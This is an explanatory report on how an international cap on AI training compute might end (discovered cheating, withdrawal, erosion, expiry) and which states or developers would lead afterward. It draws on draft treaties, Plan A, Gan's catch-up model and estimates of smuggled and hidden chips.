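# How the way an international AI compute cap ends affects which developers lead

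## What a compute cap is and the four ways it can end

An international compute cap is an agreement between states that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model or hold for AI research. To train a model, a developer runs a huge body of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure training runs in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, reports in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models on more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

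No such cap has ever existed. Calls to slow or pace AI development multiplied during 2026, but by early December no governments had agreed on a limit. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) listed the obstacles facing one proposal: a gridlocked US Congress, a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China.

Evidence about what would happen when a cap ended therefore has to come from draft treaties, formal models and a few precedents from arms control. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that authors have concentrated on the restrictions and written little about how states would loosen or end them. Yet developers start competing at full speed again when a cap ends, and some may learn of the end earlier than others or be better prepared for it.

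### Why limit computing power

Negotiators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can yet predict that with confidence before its developer has trained it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this preference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the draft treaty that MIRI summarised. Their treaty limits computing power instead, because inspectors can count it in advance.

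Computing power is also physical. Frontier training, meaning training at the level of the best current models, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI proposes to control hardware because its production depends on these few companies and because software is much harder to monitor.

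A cap of this kind slows AI without stopping it, because developers can still find better methods that reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that this algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given capability threefold each year. If that rate held, a run at a fixed limit would, after four years, match a run at the start that used about 80 times as much computing power. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress in one step. Better training data helps too. Finke concludes that a limit on training compute will not pause AI development even if it is set below what developers commonly use.

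A training limit also lets developers keep running their existing models, for customers or for their own research. This may matter more than it used to. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models, which perform better when they compute for longer on each question, as an early sign that the size of the training run may become less important.

### Two designs

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the stricter of this report's two reference designs. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. The limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers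 could keep the models above the limit that they had already trained, which numbered between 50 and 100 by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train any of them further.

To make those numbers enforceable, the draft would require each state to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site within 120 days of the agreement's start. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that allows different AI chips to be counted together. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of legal size would be of little use for breaking the ban.

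The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they also propose it here because better methods would otherwise undo the limit on hardware. The restricted areas include methods that sharply raise general capability or cut the computing power it needs, training spread over scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay open. The authors think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could make enforcement feasible, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

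MIRI's proposed agreement has no end date. It would last until states could safely build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which could take decades. A state could withdraw earlier on 12 months' notice, during which the other members could take steps to ensure that it did not leave with the capacity to build superintelligence.

The second design is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecasts. It is a year-by-year story that the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team gives *Plan A* or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

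In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040* recounts that both declare their chips and the world temporarily halts new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that companies publish their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes the next phase, in which existing companies train in audited data centres under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Around 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, development pauses almost completely. It restarts in 2040, which *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, puts at ten years after superintelligence would have arrived without the deal. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals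 people intend, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Plan A's main ceiling is on capability, but it also has a loose compute cap. According to passages quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the cap lets computing power grow at most fourfold each year and allows the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

The two designs would leave very different situations behind if they failed. Under the Scher draft, the ranking of models on the day the cap began should persist for some time, since nobody may train a bigger one and few may look for better methods. This is an inference from the rules and assumes that states obey them. Plan A aims to end the old ranking by having dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. It also projects that far more computing power will exist by then. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a race resumed after a breakdown might use ten or even a hundred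 times as much, which is why the plan provides for destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

### Four endings

Finke describes two kinds of exit. Either the agreement has achieved its purpose, or a member wants to leave even though it hasn't. Working out who leads afterwards requires a finer division, because much depends on when the other members find out. The four endings used here are inferred from several proposals and are not any single author's scheme. A compliant state is one that still keeps to the cap when another has stopped. Its warning time is the time between learning that the cap is failing and losing its position.

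A cap ends by discovered cheating when a party is found to have broken it in secret. Suppose satellite images of waste heat lead inspectors to an undeclared hall of 20,000 chips, where a ministry has been training models for fourteen months. Those fourteen months are the detection delay, during which the compliant states stayed within the cap.

In an announced withdrawal, a country openly leaves the treaty. For example, a new president might declare that the country will no longer honour the limit and give the 12 months' notice that the treaty requires. The other members then know who is leaving and when, without having to detect a violation, but they may still have to guess how much the country prepared before the announcement.

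In gradual erosion, the cap stays formally in force while loopholes, better algorithms or weak enforcement make it ineffective, so it has no specific end date. For example, inspectors might find no breach of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit for six years. By then, better algorithms might let a mid-sized company train a model within the limit that would once have needed one of the largest data centres in the world.

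An agreed expiry ends the cap on a date, or when a condition is met, that all parties accepted. For example, a treaty signed in 2030 might lapse on 1 January 2036 unless its members vote to renew it, and the vote in 2035 might fail. Developers would have known the possible date from the beginning. The restart in Plan A is also an agreed expiry, but its condition is that alignment has been solved, and governments could disagree about whether it has. An expiry can also be gradual. Finke pictures a series of increases in the limit, and notes that raising it far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement.

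Real treaties mix these endings. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, formally expired in 2026, but Astral Codex Ten notes that it was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. For anyone relying on inspections, the trouble therefore began three years before the expiry. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, so the same act can look like an exit to one side and a violation to the other.

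Erosion followed by withdrawal seems an especially plausible combination for a compute cap. International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, under narrow conditions, and Finke thinks one likely trigger would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. In that case, the cap would have been eroding for some time before a member announced its withdrawal. A government might also withdraw because it suspected cheating that nobody had yet proved. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project, a secret AI programme run on chips hidden from inspectors, against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In such cases, the date when a compliant state first had good reason to act matters more for the race than the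 date when the cap legally ends, and may come well before it.

### What it means to lead

"Leading" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a developer can lead in one sense while trailing in another. A developer may have the most capable model today, be making the fastest progress, or be the first to reach a decisive capability, a level of AI after which rivals can no longer catch up or protect themselves.

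The available figures mostly concern the most capable model today. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is close to the earlier judgement of Scher and colleagues, who thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused. They thought the next closest country after those two was perhaps a couple of years behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. No treaty could recall these models once they were released, so developers almost anywhere could restart from at least that level.

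A seven-month lead is modest if AI improves steadily, and a follower with more chips or better methods might close it. The lead could be decisive if AI speeds up its own improvement, which many researchers expect once AI can do AI research by itself. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop that might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Plan A, in a passage quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040*, assumes even faster progress, with only two months between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence on its default path. On that assumption, a rival seven months behind would not yet have expert-level AI when the leader reached superintelligence. If progress were slower, the same gap might mean little more than having a worse product for half a year.

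A treaty binds governments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek do most of the training. In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the other countries verify the result. The Scher draft requires a government that discovers an illegal run on its own territory to halt and report it. A company might cheat without its government's knowledge, and foreign governments would then have to decide whether to believe that the government didn't know.

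Countries and companies can also have different interests. Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, because they would have to publish the methods that are their main advantage over competitors. China's government, by contrast, might welcome a deal that stopped the American lead from growing. After a collapse, the United States could keep its lead over China while a different company moved in front, perhaps because it had kept its research staff during the cap and the former leader had let its own go.

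## How long a compliant state can wait before it is overtaken

If a country with a six-month lead stops, its rival may take considerably longer than six months to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for how much longer. Gan models two countries that have both paused frontier AI to find how long the leader has to react if the follower secretly starts again. The paper directly treats only one of the four endings, discovered cheating. But its central quantity, the number of months the leader can stand still before the follower passes it, also matters in the other three.

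### How a follower catches up

The model places both countries on a scale of AI capability from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The second half of the scale takes only about three months of that, because better AI speeds up AI research.

The follower starts six months behind and moves forward in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed that depends on its chips and on how good its current models are. It also picks up knowledge that the leader has already produced, for example by copying methods or by training its models on the output of the leader's models, which developers call distillation. Gan calls this second source diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

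follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. It is 10.6% in the main calibration, the set of numbers that fits the model to a chosen scenario. Diffusion drops to zero if the follower moves ahead, because there is nothing left to copy.

In the full model, each country's own research speeds up over time. Its stock of chips doubles every six months, but four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles once a year. The follower's research also gets faster as its models improve. The main result is easier to derive if own research stays at a constant speed, a.

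Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The follower's speed at that moment is a + δG₀. Every unit of gap that it closes takes δ off its speed, because there is less left to copy, so its speed decays at the rate δ. When the gap reaches zero, only the follower's own research is left and its speed is a. The catch-up time, T*, is therefore the time that a speed decaying at the rate δ takes to fall from a + δG₀ to a:

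T* = ln((a + δG₀) / a) / δ = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

A six-month lead is the distance the follower would cover in six months at the speed it had while the leader was still moving. Once the leader halts, a follower that relies partly on diffusion slows down as it catches up. Suppose it is six units behind at the time of the halt and covers one unit a month. It will take 12 months to catch up if u is about 3.9, so that roughly 0.8 of its monthly unit comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. It closes the first three units in just under four months, but the last three take more than eight because its speed falls to a fifth of what it was at the halt. A follower that relied entirely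 on its own research would continue at one unit a month and catch up in six months.

The same arithmetic shows that the leader loses most of its advantage well before it loses first place. After six months at a standstill, less than a third of the original gap remains.

The 12-month figure is an input to the model, though, and comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The stated reason for the difference is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time as given and calculates how much diffusion would make both true.

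By that route, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. This share is an estimate from the model that nobody has measured, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, the share falls from 94% for a four-month lead to 58% for an eight-month lead.

The size of the lead, about seven months on average, is better supported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured it at between 4 and 14 months since 2023, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. With a seven-month lead and the same 12-month catch-up time, the formula gives a diffusion share of about 70%. However, these measurements describe current models, while the modelled pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. AI Futures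 Project members' median estimates for a similar milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and the lead could be different by then.

A third country that started from open-weight models would also be close behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But such a country would have few chips of its own, so it would be slow to close the remaining gap.

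There is much less evidence on diffusion. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reported that Chinese developers are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of leading American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). This shows that diffusion happens, but not how much of China's progress depends on it.

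Chips may matter more than the calibration implies. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In the model, a follower with an 81% diffusion share would lose only about a fifth of its initial speed if its own research stopped completely. The comparison is loose, because release dates are a poor measure of capability and distillation needs chips too. But if a follower's own research contributes more to its progress than the model implies, a halted leader has less than 12 months before it is overtaken.

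### When a warning comes in time

If the follower secretly starts again, the leader stands still until somebody finds out, and then for as long as it takes to get its own research running. Its exposure is the detection delay plus the restart delay. The exception is a pause that is due to end sooner than that, since the leader then restarts on schedule whether or not it has found anything. The leader still has a lead when it restarts if

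the shorter of (detection delay + restart delay) and (remaining pause) < catch-up time

Suppose catch-up takes 12 months and restarting takes two. Inspectors then have ten months to find the violation, a period Gan calls the response window. If they find it after seven months, the leader has five months of warning time and needs two of them to restart.

To stay ahead after that, the leader has to progress at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace when both have equally capable models on the same date. The leader could match that pace by putting only 0.86% of its computing power into capability research.

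The same threshold applies to a leader that slows down without stopping. This is closer to what a compute cap does, since developers can keep looking for better methods under the limit. If the leader's slow progress at least matches the follower's own research, the gap shrinks towards a fixed size and never closes. If it doesn't, the follower eventually overtakes the leader. In one run of the full model, a leader that put 0.5% of its computing power into capability research lost its lead after about 20 months. Slowing down hurts even a leader above the threshold, because a smaller gap leaves it less time before it is overtaken if it later has to stop altogether.

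Using catch-up time as a deadline assumes that a government warned in time will restart. It also assumes that a leader loses its position when it is overtaken, although in this calibration an overtaken leader still reaches the top of the scale first.

### Why the time runs down during a pause

The 12-month figure applies only if the follower starts cheating on the first day. Gan calculates that the follower catches up in 10.25 months if it waits six months, 8.61 if it waits a year, 7.10 if it waits a year and a half, and 5.74 if it waits two years.

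Tests of the two countries' models would show the same gap at month 24 as at the start, because both countries have stopped improving their models. But both keep buying chips. With the stock doubling every six months, a follower that breaks out at month 24 has 16 times as many chips as it had when the pause began, and four times the research capacity. Diffusion does not speed up in this way, because it depends only on the gap.

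The simple formula comes close to these results. If a doubles, u halves, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 8.2. If a quadruples, it falls to about 5.1. The length of the whole development period hardly matters. When Gan doubles it from 18 months to 36, the catch-up time after a two-year pause rises from 5.74 months to 5.80.

A single detection deadline written into a treaty would therefore stop working as the pause went on. Suppose inspectors must find any violation within a year, which is soon enough on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests either shortening the deadline over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

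The catch-up time shrinks faster when chips accumulate faster. The model assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is also the most that Plan A would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold, so the assumption is somewhat fast for the world and about right for a leading company. In this model, an agreement that froze the stock of chips would also freeze the catch-up time. Better methods would have much the same effect as extra chips, but the calculation omits them because both countries are supposed to have stopped looking for them. If a compute cap allowed that research, the catch-up time could shrink even with no new chips.

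The AI Futures Project fears that the chips that pile up during an agreement would speed up any resumed race. Those chips help the leader too once it restarts. A large stock therefore gives the leader less time to notice a violation, but lets it recover faster if it notices in time.

Quicker detection costs money, and the countries may eventually decide it isn't worth it. Gan models this as a small game in which each government compares the cost of monitoring with what it gains from the pause. With the payoffs in the main example, both are willing to pay as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause, or at month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. No evidence supports the payoffs,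 so these dates illustrate how the factors interact and can't serve as forecasts.

The monitoring in this game also only has to make cheating not worth the risk. At the start of the pause, that takes at least about a 32% chance of catching a violator in time. If monitoring only meets that minimum, a leader whose rival cheats anyway would probably find out too late.

### Rivals with similar computing power

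In the main calibration, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. That seems low for China, whose companies train models within months of the frontier, although it could be right if they keep up mainly through distillation. Gan also tries stronger followers, which each start six months behind and get a smaller share of their progress from diffusion.

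| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | At month 12 | At month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main calibration) | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| None, equal computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

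A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips now than the leader had when it did the same work. The catch-up time also shrinks faster for stronger followers, because new chips speed up their own research but not diffusion. At month 24, the follower with equal computing power needs only about five weeks to catch up.

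Policy can lengthen the catch-up time, which is 12 months in the main calibration. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25%, which represents chip controls, raises it to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security at the leader's laboratories, raises it to 14.9 months. Plan A would have companies publish their methods, deliberately giving up some of this protection to make verification easier.

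If two countries have equally capable models, whichever cheats has no gap to close and is ahead from the first day. How long the compliant country can wait then depends on how large a lead it can still respond to. Gan leaves this open and tries several values. If the decisive lead equals the progress a full-speed developer makes in its first 12 months, a country that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to build it. One that starts at month 12 needs 7.02 months, and one that starts at month 24 needs 3.86.

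### One pair of countries and four endings

In this example, country A leads country B by six months when both halt frontier development for 36 months, and everything else follows Gan's main calibration. A can stand still for just under 12 months before B overtakes it if B starts advancing on the first day of the halt, for 8.61 months if B starts a year later, and for 5.74 months if B starts after two years.

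A could also be the one to break out, leaving B as the compliant state. B is already behind, so it would have to respond before A's lead grew beyond recovery. Gan assumes B has 12 months to do this throughout the pause, rather than deriving the period. This assumption is generous to B because A's chips accumulate too. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, B's time to respond would shrink from 12 months to 7.02 and then 3.86, as it does between equals.

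This report applies these numbers to all four endings, but Gan's paper covers only a secret advance and the scheduled end of the pause. In each ending, A's exposure is the number of months that B advances while A does not.

If B cheats and is caught, A is exposed for as long as inspectors take to detect the cheating plus the time A needs to restart, unless the pause ends first. Suppose inspectors take five months to find B's covert project and A needs two more to restart. After those seven months, A is still ahead if B began at month 12 but behind if B began at month 24. If B begins at about month 32 or later, the pause ends before B can catch up, so A restarts in time even if nobody finds the project.

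When B announces its withdrawal, A loses no time detecting what B does afterward. A is exposed from the day B resumes frontier development until the day A does. If B leaves immediately and is ready to resume, A is exposed for its whole restart delay. If B gives 12 months' notice and keeps to the cap until the notice runs out, A can prepare during that year and is exposed only for any restart delay that remains, which may be none. Any secret work B did before the announcement adds to A's exposure, as it would with cheating.

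When a cap erodes gradually, no clear date marks its end, so A's exposure begins when B makes progress that the cap should have prevented and that A does not match. That exposure ends when A starts using the same loophole or abandons the cap. The time A takes to conclude that the cap no longer holds B back takes the place of the detection delay, and it could be long because B may not have broken any rule. If B is working at a third of its normal pace, nine months count as roughly three months of exposure. If A is also improving its models under the cap, only B's additional progress counts.

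With an agreed expiry, both countries know the date, and A is exposed only for as long as its restart delay exceeds B's. If B needs one month after the expiry to resume and A needs four, A is exposed for three months. If A is ready first, it is not exposed. A could easily absorb a three-month gap early in the pause. By month 36, however, B needs less time to catch up than the 4.2 months it needed around month 32, so the same three-month gap would use up most or all of A's lead.

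## The case that a secret violator starts ahead

A state that secretly violates a compute cap chooses when to start, so its rivals have no date to prepare for. They keep to the limit while it works and get no warning until somebody discovers the project, when the violator may already be ahead.

The argument is strong on timing but weaker on scale, because a hidden project can't use most of its country's chips.

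### What the choice of date is worth

Suppose that B, the follower in the example of countries A and B, secretly resumes development. Inspectors discover the project six months later, and A needs two more months to restart, so A's exposure is eight months. In Gan's main calibration, B needs 8.61 months to catch up if it resumes at month 12 of the pause, so A restarts about 18 days before B would catch up. If B resumes at month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, so it overtakes A about a week before inspectors discover the project and more than two months before A restarts.

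The inspectors work equally fast in both cases. Only the starting date differs, and B picks it. Waiting also shortens the time B must hide before it gets ahead. Gan models discovery as a random event that is equally likely in every month. In the main example, with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, inspectors take 18 months on average to discover the project and have only a 28% chance of discovering it within six months. If A needs two months to restart, the chance that B overtakes A before A can resume is 57% if B starts on the first day, 69% if it starts at month 12, and 81% if it starts at month 24. These percentages follow from Gan's detection formula but do not appear in the paper. They also depend on made-up payoffs, so the upward trend is more informative than the individual numbers.

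Overtaking A may not be enough for B to win. If B starts on the first day and A notices nothing, B leads from month 12, but A restarts on schedule at month 36 and reaches the top of Gan's scale first, at month 39.6. This happens because B slows down once it has nobody left to copy, while A restarts with three years' worth of new chips. B's two-year lead would decide the contest only if B could use it during that time, say to gain a military advantage that A couldn't undo.

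Inside B, the team that ran the hidden project would benefit most, perhaps a state laboratory that had never led the field. B's other companies would have been held back for as long as A's.

### When the leader cheats

If A cheats, B has to respond before A's lead becomes too large to overcome. Gan's main example assumes that B always has 12 months to do this, so an eight-month exposure is never too long. In the last two rows of the table, A's stock of chips grows instead, and B's time runs out once A has made a certain amount of progress.

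| Who cheats, and when a response comes too late | Months available if cheating starts on the first day | At month 12 | At month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cheats; too late once B overtakes A | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| A cheats; too late once A makes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress | 12.0 | 7.02 | 3.86 |
| A cheats; too late once A makes 18 months' worth of full-speed progress | 18.0 | 11.24 | 6.52 |

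If cheating is discovered after six months and the victim takes two more to restart, either country can respond in time to cheating that began on the first day. If B starts cheating at month 12, A barely keeps its lead. If A starts cheating then, B responds about a month too late if 12 months of progress is decisive, but comfortably in time if A needs 18. When cheating starts at month 24, neither country responds in time under any of these assumptions. In the harshest case, inspectors would have to discover A's project in under two months for B to respond in time.

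A follower that cheats successfully overtakes the leader, while a leader that cheats extends its lead. If the leader cheats, a follower that complied may no longer be able to match it, even if it could have when the pause began.

### How many chips a state could hide

All these periods assume that the cheater can use its full stock of chips. Gan's follower secretly resumes its normal programme with everything it has bought since the pause began. Under a well-verified cap, most of those chips would sit in monitored data centres, and the covert project could use only those inspectors had missed. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would barely grow. The catch-up time would stop shrinking, so B would gain much less by waiting until month 24. Gan does not model this case, in which the size of the hidden stock matters at least as much as how long B waits.

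The most detailed public estimates come from Plan A. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Plan A team expects the United States and China to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most of these chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the team would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion under *additional research for plan a*, describes a scenario in which China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. The team estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

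Plan A assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so that range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader in the same discussion gives the median as 1.5 million, and the team replies that this figure does not account for detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the figure is smaller, about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total. The team admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

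Chip smuggling offers a partial check on these estimates, because it shows how many chips have already evaded a government's controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

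The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

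The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, and draws partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its smuggling estimate therefore depends partly on an analogy with other crimes, and isn't independent evidence of how well governments detect smuggled chips.

Smuggled chips also differ from a covert project's chips because many buyers may own them and buying them is legal in China, so a Chinese government that joined a cap could declare them. However, they weaken the idea that inspectors could use sales records to find nearly all chips, since a record may end at a firm that passed the chips on. And 660,000 H100-equivalents would be more than enough for the covert project in Plan A's cheating branch, if the Chinese government could gather them and they still worked in 2029.

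Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, try to bound the hidden stock by counting the chips that can be traced. They start from an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of the total, well above Plan A's 1.5%. However, the dataset relies on public information, whereas governments under a treaty could demand records and send inspectors. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15% of the total.

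### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observers can detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly from satellite images, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They warn that this threshold comes from a single analysis of open sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The threshold also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is hiding a site, they say, observers can't rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

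Plan A's 500,000 is 50 times the 10,000 figure, and its team thinks inspectors would very probably find a project that large. The team expects to be very confident by 2040 that none exists, but this relies partly on technology that has yet to be developed, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their owners' secrets. It estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It sees a much higher chance, about 50%, that the deal itself dissolves or degrades significantly by then.

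Other researchers also expect several methods to work better together than any one alone. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), argue that each method can cover weaknesses in the others, though they note that some hardware-based methods still need development and haven't been shown to work in practice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a combination of chip registration, whistleblowers and inspections that would make it "highly unlikely" for an illegal training operation to stay secret. MIRI designed the treaty itself, and its judgement is more about whether inspectors would find the operation than how soon.

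A site small enough to be hard to detect can still be very large relative to a cap. The 16 H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day, and a project with 500,000 in about half an hour. Real runs on so many chips would be less efficient, but under a limit that low, even a project near the threshold of detection would still have far more computing power than it needed to pass the best legal model trained since the cap began.

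### Whether so small a project could overtake anyone

The main objection to the claim that a secret violator starts ahead is that a project with a fraction of a percent of the world's chips would fall too far behind to catch up. Plan A assumes that about half of its 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which gives the legal side 200 times as much research computing power as a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with even 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

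CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can match American developers with far fewer chips overall if it concentrates enough of them in one place. This is a reason to look at the size of the largest single project instead of the national total. Concentrating chips helps a secret violator today, but less each year, because CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

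What a covert project could do with 500,000 H100-equivalents therefore depends on when the cap starts. The largest data centre listed in Epoch AI's *data centers*, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million. If a cap began now, the covert project would have almost half as much compute as that site. In Plan A's scenario for 2029, it would be tiny by comparison. However, the Plan A team is much more worried about covert projects if the deal comes after AI can automate coding, because the cheater would have less progress left to make. The team thinks the odds look very good if the deal comes a year before that point, and better still if it comes earlier.

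A violator's chance of taking the lead also depends on whether legal developers are still advancing. In Plan A, legal companies keep training better models until around 2035, so a covert project has to outpace competitors with far more chips. In Gan's pause, A stops improving its models, and B only has to reach the level where A stopped. A slow project can do that with enough time, so the objection is much stronger under Plan A than under a strict halt.

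### How leaks would close the gap

A small project can make up for missing chips by using what others have already discovered. Gan's constant-speed formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Because research speed in the model rises more slowly than computing power, a covert project with a hundredth of B's chips would still do its own research at a tenth of B's normal speed. The table shows how long such projects would take to close a six-month gap with a halted leader if their stock of chips never grew. Gan does not calculate these times, which depend on the uncertain 81% diffusion share.

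| Chips available to B's covert project | Catch-up time with normal diffusion (months) | With half the normal rate | With no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of B's chips | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| A quarter | 16 | 24 | 59 |
| A hundredth | 28 | 46 | 295 |

If diffusion continues as normal, taking away 99% of B's chips raises its catch-up time from 12 months to only 28, still within the 36-month pause. If B can copy nothing, the same loss raises it from 30 months to almost 25 years. The 28-month estimate is surely too optimistic for the cheater, because copying also takes chips and the project would have to stay hidden throughout. Still, the table suggests that a follower's covert project depends at least as much on leaks as on hidden chips.

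A cheating leader has no one to copy. With a hundredth of its chips, A would need at least ten years to make 12 months of full-speed progress. Good control of chips therefore restrains a cheating leader more than a cheating follower.

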